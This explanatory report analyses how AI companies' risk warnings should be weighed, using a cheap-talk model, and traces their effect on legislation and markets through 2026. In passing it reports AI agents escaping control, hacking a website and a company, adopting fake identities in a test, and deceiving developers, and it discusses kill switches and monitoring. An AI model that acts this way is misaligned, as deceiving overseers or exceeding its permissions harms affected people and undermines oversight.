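Suppose the true risk from AI, m, is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The chief executive of an AI company knows m. A minister who doesn't know m has to decide how strict to make the rules, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The minister wants the strictness to equal m. The executive wants it to equal m + b, where b is the executive's bias towards strictness. Each loses the square of the distance between the strictness they wanted and the strictness they get.

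If the minister believed exact numbers, an executive with a bias of 0.05 who knew that the risk was 0.40 would report 0.45. A minister who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the executive would report 0.50 instead, and soon the minister could learn nothing from the numbers. A few broad messages, such as "low", "serious" and "catastrophic", can still inform the minister, because an executive who wants to exaggerate has to move up to the next message, which will often prompt a stricter response than even the executive wants.

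The minister responds to each message by setting strictness at the midpoint of the range of risks it covers. At the boundary between two ranges, the executive must be indifferent between the two messages, so the executive's preferred strictness must be halfway between the two midpoints. Suppose the lower range has length L, the upper range has length U, and the executive's preferred strictness is b above the boundary. The lower midpoint is then L/2 + b below the preferred strictness, and the upper midpoint is U/2 − b above it. These distances are equal only if U = L + 4b.

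Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, as Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. If there are N messages and the lowest range has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the executive can use at most three. From lowest to highest, the three ranges have lengths of 0.4/3 (about 0.13), about 0.33 and about 0.53, which puts the boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47.

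| Message | Risks covered, speaker biased towards alarm | Minister's choice | Risks covered, speaker biased towards reassurance | Minister's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Serious" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "Catastrophic" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

The strongest warning is the least precise, because it covers more than half of the risk scale. When an executive known to favour strict rules calls the risk low, the minister learns a lot, because the executive would have preferred to report a higher risk.

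The table also shows the reverse case, in which the executive wants looser rules than the minister does. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) uses this setup. Each range is now 4b shorter than the one below it, with boundaries near 0.53 and 0.87, so "low" is the vaguest message and "catastrophic" the most precise. A reassurance from a company that dislikes regulation is therefore as uninformative as an alarm from a company that wants it.

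At b = 0.25, even two messages are impossible, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1. The minister ignores the executive and chooses 0.5. Communication can also fail when the bias is small, because there is always a "babbling equilibrium" in which the speaker says anything, the listener pays no attention, and neither has a reason to change.

In this model, speakers don't gain from being vague. With b = 0.05 and three messages, the executive's average loss is about 0.018. If the minister could see the true risk, the loss would be 0.0025, about a seventh as much. The executive would therefore be better off proving what they know, but they can't, and a minister who knows their bias won't take an exact number at face value.

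The model assumes that the executive knows the risk exactly, which nobody does for AI, and that the minister knows the size and direction of the executive's bias. Listeners disagree even about the direction, since President Trump thinks the warnings are exaggerated and Coxon thinks the companies have been too quiet. A minister who can't tell whether an executive overstates or understates the risk doesn't know which half of the table to use.

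The model also has only one speaker and one question. With several speakers, Lu (2017) finds that the best people to consult have small biases that point in opposite directions, although even they will not reveal everything. With more than one question, even heavily biased speakers can be useful. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, but not that both are excellent. By the same logic, a campaigner who always wants more money for AI safety might be a poor guide to how much to spend, but a good one to whether defending against cyberattacks or engineered viruses deserves it more.

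### Marketing and regulatory capture

Critics of the AI companies think the companies are heavily biased by their commercial interests. Some regard the companies' warnings as advertising, since saying that a product could take over the internet implies that it is powerful. Others see the warnings as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

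The timing gives the advertising charge some support. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. The restriction was a safety measure, but announcing it also let customers know how good the model was. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. UA.News' *Bitcoin falls to a four-month low after AI company Anthropic goes public* reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and that they closed the first day at $97.17. OpenAI has postponed its own listing. HuffPost Greece's *Χαμηλό δύο ετών για το Bitcoin* reports that Anthropic's shares rose again after the encryption warning in December, as did those of several cybersecurity companies.

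These prices show that the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but not that they attracted them. Angelo suggests that dramatic predictions about jobs may help justify AI companies' valuations. That is plausible, because a customer might pay a lot for software that can replace half its junior staff. It is harder to see why anyone would pay more for software that might kill them, so the accusation that warnings are advertising fits claims about capability better than claims about extinction.

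Amodei himself writes that a reputation for safety is commercially useful. In the November essay, he says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that these sometimes attract customers too. He thinks this is good because it pushes competitors to copy the practices. The commercial benefit also means that Anthropic would have a reason to talk about safety even if its leaders didn't care about it.

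The charge of regulatory capture rests mainly on who is proposing the rules. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings as they tried to shape how governments control AI. Two months later, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. A large company could afford the risk assessments and audits more easily than a start-up could. But the speed limit, a waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities, would first affect whichever company is ahead, which could well be Anthropic. If every company had to wait equally long, however, the leader might keep its lead.

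Some of the evidence counts against both charges. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took too little account of the risks, according to Khaleej Times. So they probably didn't invent their concern to help a share sale, although people with a sincere concern can choose a profitable moment to express it.

If alarm were good marketing, we would also expect more companies to use it. LeCun played down the risk while he worked at Meta, which was competing for the same customers and engineers as the companies raising the alarm. Meta had an interest in playing down the risk, because it let anyone download its models and strict licensing would have threatened that. Companies with different business models can profit from opposite messages, so it is easy to find a motive for either message.

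California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was a better test of whether AI companies had been warning about extinction in order to get themselves regulated. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made some of them, concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. If the companies had wanted regulation, most of them would probably have supported the bill rather than opposed it.

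The opposition to SB 1047 doesn't refute a subtler version of the capture charge, that big AI companies want only rules that hurt their competitors. The bill would have burdened big companies and exempted smaller developers, so companies with that aim would have opposed it, as would companies that wanted no rules. The episode also suggests that Altman gave up little by signing the extinction statement 15 months earlier, since his signature did not commit OpenAI to support the first major bill on the subject.

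Marketing and lobbying probably explain the timing and tone of some warnings, but they don't explain well why the founders of these companies were worried in the first place.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that shows belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold that belief. Its cost must therefore depend on what the sender knows or believes, as the cost of lying does. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes this kind of cost from "burned money", which costs every sender the same. When a rich company burns money, it mainly shows that it is rich, not that it believes what it says.

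In November, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and estimated that the decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low. They expect a larger effect from the company's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

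A delay that barely affects the danger can still be good evidence of what a company believes, if it costs the company a lot. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this one cost, because Anthropic could use the idle chips for other research or to serve customers, and it might have needed some of the six weeks anyway. It also announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised the money. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than an essay would be, but a company that only wanted to look careful might have done the same.

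Embedded evaluators are a stronger signal. Amodei reports that the outside evaluators he promised in September have begun work at Anthropic, where they can check whether its safety practices work as described. Letting evaluators in is riskier for a company that has been lying than for one that does what it says, because they could expose the lies. The signal's strength depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can publish what they find, and whether the company can dismiss them. Amodei and Lifland both want Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Having them would then no longer distinguish one company from another, but more of the companies' claims could be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Compulsory evaluators would bring ministers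 much closer to the second situation.

OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to replace their own cryptography by mid-2027 is also a costly signal. The replacement takes a lot of engineering work, which would make little sense if they had exaggerated the weaknesses for publicity.

A costly signal is evidence of what someone believes, but the belief can still be wrong. Many investors sold Bitcoin at a heavy loss in the first week of December. They were evidently sincere, but there was still no public evidence that anyone could break Bitcoin's signatures. Similarly, Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is afraid of AI, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone.

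Self-interest doesn't make a claim false. Cybersecurity companies profit when people worry about weaknesses in encryption, but those weaknesses are real. Listeners should still give a self-interested warning less weight, and how much less depends on how often the speaker would give such warnings even if there were no danger.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is serious. A company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise the minister's estimate to about 27%. The same warning should raise it to about 69% if it came from someone who would also warn 90% of the time if the danger were serious, but only 10% of the time if it weren't. If the company would warn just as often either way, its warning is no evidence that the danger is serious or that it is small, so the estimate should stay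 at 20%.

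## Have public claims about AI risk changed what governments do?

A government measure that follows a public warning may have had another cause. The warning probably influenced the measure if it came before officials had decided what to do, if they cited it or took advice from the people behind it, if the measure addresses the danger it described, and if other likely causes, such as an accident or an election, explain the measure less well. Citation alone is weak evidence, because politicians often quote experts to support what they already planned to do.

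The same test works for reassurances, though their influence is harder to see because a minister who believes that AI is safe may never introduce a bill, and we can't count bills that were never introduced.

Speeches, summits and draft bills show that a claim about AI risk has reached a government's agenda, but they don't require any company to behave differently.

### 2023: Brussels and Bletchley Park

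In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite this as a sign that stories of catastrophic AI are already shaping policy. But in the same speech she offered AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models, which does not seem like a precaution.

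The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in 2021, before the warnings. Parliament's committees voted to add duties for developers of large general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, almost three weeks before the extinction statement. The success of ChatGPT explains that addition well enough. In April, a dozen members of the Parliament had written that they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter but disagreed with its more alarmist claims.

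The warnings probably had more effect on later details. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk, and its preamble mentions problems of control among the risks. Bareis and colleagues point out that Bengio later chaired one of the groups that wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code must assess the risk of losing control of a model. A chatbot's popularity would not explain that clause, so this is fairly good evidence that warnings helped to shape a binding law.

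In Britain, the order of events makes it harder to credit the extinction statement with changing policy. Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to a taskforce on large models in April 2023. On 24 May, Sunak discussed "existential threats" with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street. The statement came out on 30 May, and eight days later Sunak announced the summit that took place at Bletchley Park in November. The executives may well have influenced him more in private than by signing the statement, although he quoted it in a speech a week before the summit.

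The summit did match the warnings in that it was about frontier models. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. But the declaration was not binding, and the British institute could test a company's models only if the company agreed. Sunak said in his speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. The signatories of the extinction statement had asked governments to make the risk a priority, which a government could do by holding a summit.

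Two days before the summit, President Biden went further with an executive order that made companies report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Influences other than warnings played a part here too. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, said that Biden had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

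### 2024: SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was more directly linked to the people who warned of extinction. Bareis and colleagues write that the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-drafted the bill. The California legislature's records list Senator Scott Wiener as its author and three groups as its sponsors, the state's term for outside groups that propose a bill or campaign for it. The sponsors were the Center's lobbying arm; Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with economic inequality; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against biased algorithms.

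The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, along with expensive modifications of them. Developers had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which mainly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. Wiener and the sponsors had turned a one-sentence warning into thresholds that a court could apply, without mentioning extinction.

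Opponents made alarming claims of their own. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned with more than 100 of them that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener replied that this was false, since prosecutors could have charged only people who lied to the government under oath, and he later removed that provision too. Other opponents predicted that the bill would drive start-ups out of California, although very few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model. Opponents' argument about open models was stronger, because a developer can't easily control what people do with a model they have downloaded. Among the bill's supporters, Hinton and Bengio called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, while Wiener presented it as a light-touch measure.

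Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, he argued, so a law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He had also heard months of warnings about the state's economy, some from Democrats in Congress.

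The warnings about AI risk explain SB 1047 at least as well as any AI accident or election in 2024. They led the legislature of California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, to pass a detailed bill, but it did not become law.

### 2025: Paris and the renamed institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

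Britain had probably begun planning the change to its institute before Vance spoke, because governments rarely redesign an institution in three days. In January, the Labour government had published a plan to use AI to raise economic growth, and Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks before the speech. Vance was probably announcing a change in US policy that the election had already brought about. Britain had reasons to follow, since it wanted American investment and the new administration's goodwill. Later in February, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed a promised bill on the most powerful models because they wanted to align with Washington. If that report is right, optimism and competition had more effect on Britain's rules than on its institute, which kept testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities under the new name.

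Bareis and colleagues argue that Vance's ties to Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped to bring existential risk to the centre of US policymaking in this period, but the administration's decisions don't support this. Bareis and colleagues also describe Musk's alliance with Trump as perhaps the most striking meeting of existential-risk thinking and political power. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, but Trump, whom he helped to elect, abolished the main federal reporting rule for frontier models.

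State governments weren't focused on catastrophe either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports that US state committees on AI had published. The reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks and tended to discuss the risks only briefly.

The Trump administration also tried to stop states from passing their own AI rules. Congress rejected its proposal for a 10-year moratorium on such rules. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The letter worked through the White House's power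 over other Republicans, so it didn't have to convince anyone in Utah that AI was safe. Fiefia later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

### The summer of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the same administration had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. It had no law designed for this, and Axios calls the result "improvised regulation". Axios says fears of cyberattacks forced it on officials who publicly favoured deregulation. In private, officials admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

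These interventions affected companies more directly than anything agreed at Bletchley. Talk of extinction does not explain them well, because a president trying to prevent extinction would have had little reason to focus on hacking. Officials can also have a model's hacking ability tested before release, but nobody can test whether the model would cause extinction.

In the same weeks, the heads of the three leading companies each published a plan for regulation. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

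Congress was already working on a bill. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it into 11 bills so that eight committees would not all have to consider the whole text (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, the day two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. News of the Hugging Face attack had broken that week (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026), but the FRONTIER Act can't have been a response to it, because most of the thinking behind the bill was at least seven weeks old.

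### September in Washington

On 4 September, Irwin (2026) complained in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that legislators were focused on other things. By then they knew about the Hugging Face incident, a British test in which an Anthropic model had adopted fake identities, and a German website that OpenAI's agents had hacked in May. Coxon resigned a few days later. By 11 September, four House Democrats were circulating a letter asking Speaker Johnson to bring the House back and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. Solender (2026) reports in *Scoop* that members of both parties had proposed similarly drastic measures since the researchers' warnings. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Action, not vacation* that 107 Democrats had signed the letter by 16 September.

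This is the best evidence that warnings moved Congress in 2026. The incidents had been public for weeks without prompting a similar response. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate was away until 14 September and House Democrats had already asked in August for AI executives to testify. The letter also cited other grounds for acting, including large cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and recent reports of misuse, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

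The legislators were asking for urgency more than for any particular rule. The letter cited existing bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Even the most radical proposal in Congress came before Coxon's resignation. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill is closer to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition than to anything Coxon wrote. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance, so the ban could start much earlier than one based on Bostrom's definition.

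On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch" controlled by the company rather than the government. Kennedy's worst case was a model that improved itself until people could no longer control it. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

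The two senators disagreed partly because they meant different things by "AI". Kennedy was thinking of a runaway frontier model, and Paul was thinking of software in a clinic. The idea of requiring a full shutdown capability wasn't new, since SB 1047 would have done so two years earlier.

The White House refused to slow AI development. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said that whoever won the AI race would win everything else. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told AI companies to regulate themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports.

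Johnson drew the same conclusion from the executives' words. *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* (Shutt) quotes him as saying, "If they want to slow it down, they should." He added that Congress could not write good rules because it lacked the laboratories' latest information. He treated the warnings as a reason not to legislate, since the people giving them knew the most about the danger and could stop causing it. Amodei's "we must slow" could be read that way. The day after Johnson spoke, the House left for a seven-week break.

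On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee receive the results. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and a slower pace, but the accord included only a weak form of outside evaluation and nothing to slow the pace. He called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and auditors are a more natural response to those than to a warning about the speed of progress.

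Trump also ordered the government that day to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. He adopted the vocabulary of people who fear superintelligence but rejected their claims about it, so counting how often officials use such words would be a bad way to measure influence.

The administration followed up in October by creating a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

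### Beijing's response

Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was milder, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

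Three days later, Global Times made the same charge against Amodei's opponents. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China, because Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also talked about staying ahead. Amodei's essay thus seems to have confirmed an existing suspicion, and his request for chip controls gave Chinese officials an easy reason to ignore the rest of it.

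The two governments still talked about the risks. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said the governments planned to discuss the safety of frontier AI in mid-September, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping on 24 September. Diplomats could hardly have arranged this in the two days since the essay. After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Because AI agents had escaped over the summer, an incident channel would be useful even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and it doesn't require either country to slow down.

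### Incidents, data centres and the election

Jasmine Sun, a technology writer, thinks the Hugging Face attack mattered more than the warnings. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert said that repeatedly telling people everyone is going to die wakes them up. Sun answered that people had been talking about extinction for a while, and that many journalists had dismissed such talk as speculation until agents that OpenAI could not control hacked a real company. The two explanations can both be true, since Coxon's posts would probably have reached fewer people in a year without rogue agents, and the attack alone hadn't got 107 members of Congress to sign anything.

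Anger about data centres, which use a lot of electricity, was also growing. Sun said that in mid-August politicians were talking about data centres far more than about rogue agents. In the week when Johnson refused to schedule votes on AI safety, he was planning a vote on legislation to stop data centres from raising people's energy bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about extinction could have given the same answer.

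Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before Coxon resigned. In a survey earlier in the year, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In a September poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (cited in AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The questions differ, so these polls can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

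The midterm elections gave Democrats another reason to demand that the House stay in session. All 107 signatories were Democrats, and their leader, Jeffries, also cited grocery prices, health care and the war in Iran when he attacked the break. But the elections can't explain why Republicans such as Kennedy broke with their president. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, backed a kill switch in October.

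One way to separate these causes is by the kind of bill each would produce. Rogue agents should lead to bills about controlling them, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican announced on 9 September. It would have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents, and they cited Hugging Face as the reason for it. Anger about data centres should lead to bills about electricity. Fear that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control should lead to limits on how companies use AI to build its successors, and such limits began to appear in November.

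### Three federal proposals

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Later that month, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The July version would have overridden many state rules on frontier models, while the new one would let stronger state laws stand. The election explains that change better than warnings about AI risk do, because Trahan now needed Republican votes less. The revision also treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk and would make companies disclose and audit it, which the election did not require.

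Warnings were only one source of this fear. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traces the alarm that month to a report that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's development, and to similar evidence from OpenAI. These were also public claims, but they described something the companies had measured, so legislators did not have to rely on a prediction.

Three serious proposals existed by 4 December, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

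| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a new model | Government can block it | Needs approval | Government can block it |
| Limits on growth in capabilities | No | No | Regulator could require them |
| Republican backers | None | None | One |

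The SAFE AI Act shows the influence of the September warnings most clearly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes its provision that CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. People had been debating these limits since the summer under the name of pacing. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Concern about hacked websites or electricity bills would not lead a legislator to write these provisions. But Sara Jacobs, who co-wrote the draft, mentioned agents that had broken rules or deceived their developers in tests when she explained her concern to the San Diego broadcaster KPBS (*AI industry leaders’ calling for more regulations sparks national debate*). So the incidents probably convinced her that the problem was real,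 and the advocates of pacing supplied a remedy.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, CAISI could not limit the growth of capabilities until about July 2028. Amodei's warning about the internet concerned an earlier period, from March to September 2027.

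Companies that warn about AI risk do not always support measures that match their warnings. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. A legislator who took Anthropic's warnings seriously would have had to go beyond its bill, as all three December proposals do.

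### What has become law

Jacobs said in September that there were "basically no statutory safeguards" at the federal level, apart from a few provisions on matters such as AI in the control of nuclear weapons. The binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states and were heavily influenced by the bill that Newsom vetoed.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Wiener used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it applies to models above a threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including losing control of a model, and to report serious incidents to the state. Warnings of catastrophe did lead to a law in California, but only after legislators dropped the yearly audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably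 risky models.

Other states followed. Tam reports in *United States* that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and a narrower Connecticut law protects whistleblowers. Lawyers cited by Hendrix think the federal draft of June 2026 drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal before Congress, also uses the 10^26 threshold, which had appeared in Biden's revoked order, then in a vetoed bill and then in a state law.

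## How do these claims affect investment?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price changes as soon as investors revise their forecasts of those profits. Nvidia sells the chips that other companies use to train and run AI models, and its share price depends on how many chips investors expect those companies to buy over the next several years. If the head of an AI company says that development should slow down, Nvidia's share price can fall before anyone cancels an order.

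Even a delay costs shareholders money, because a dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar today. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, a slowdown that delayed all of a chip company's profits by six months would reduce the company's value by almost 5%, even if it eventually sold just as many chips. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank, quoted in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, said investors had priced AI and chip shares on the assumption of "a relentless pace of technological progress", so "even a possible delay can trigger profit-taking".

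### 14 September 2026

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on a Saturday, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it by the time markets opened on Monday 14 September. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% (ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026)). In New York, Nvidia closed 3.4% lower, its rival AMD lost more than 4%, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost 5.9% (The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026)). Intel was down 6.43%, though that figure may be from during the day rather than the close (International Business Times' *Intel Corporation Shares Slide 6.43% to $96.32*).

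Shares in some of the companies that spend the most on AI rose. In the late morning, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). These gains could have reversed before the close, as Meta had been down more than 1.4% at one point in early trading. But Alphabet and Meta probably did end the day higher, because communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes them, closed up 2.79%, according to *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026). It's harder to tell whether Microsoft did, because its sector, technology, closed down 1.67%.

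Intraday figures made the day look worse than it was. Mint's *US market crash* reported that Nvidia fell 4.3% and Intel 8%, but those were their lowest points of the day. The S&P 500 index closed only 0.5% lower, and more of its stocks rose than fell.

Share prices fell again on Tuesday, but RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move Mostly Lower On Higher Treasury Yields, Crude Oil Prices* (2026) attributed the fall to oil and the bond market and did not mention AI. On Wednesday, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years. The following Monday, 21 September, the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record high, about 3% above its level before Amodei's essay. Intel rose 12.2% that day and AMD about 10%. Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reports that investors saw signs that AI spending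 was still growing despite the warnings. Oil prices and bond yields also fell that day, which helped most shares. By the end of that week, Intel was trading at about $123, almost 20% more than before the essay, judging by figures in NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%*.

The warnings therefore didn't cause a lasting fall in the price of AI shares that month. They may still have had a lasting effect, since prices might have risen further without them.

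### What investors thought would slow down

Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that on the morning of 14 September, some investors doubted the fall would last, because nobody agreed on what the slowdown Amodei wanted would look like. David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, said in CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* that markets were "trying to figure out what the pace is" and that the winners and losers would depend on it. Amodei had written that he did not want to halt training, but he had not said how much he wanted to slow it.

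The details of a slowdown matter to investors because AI companies use chips both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A slowdown could reduce either use or both.

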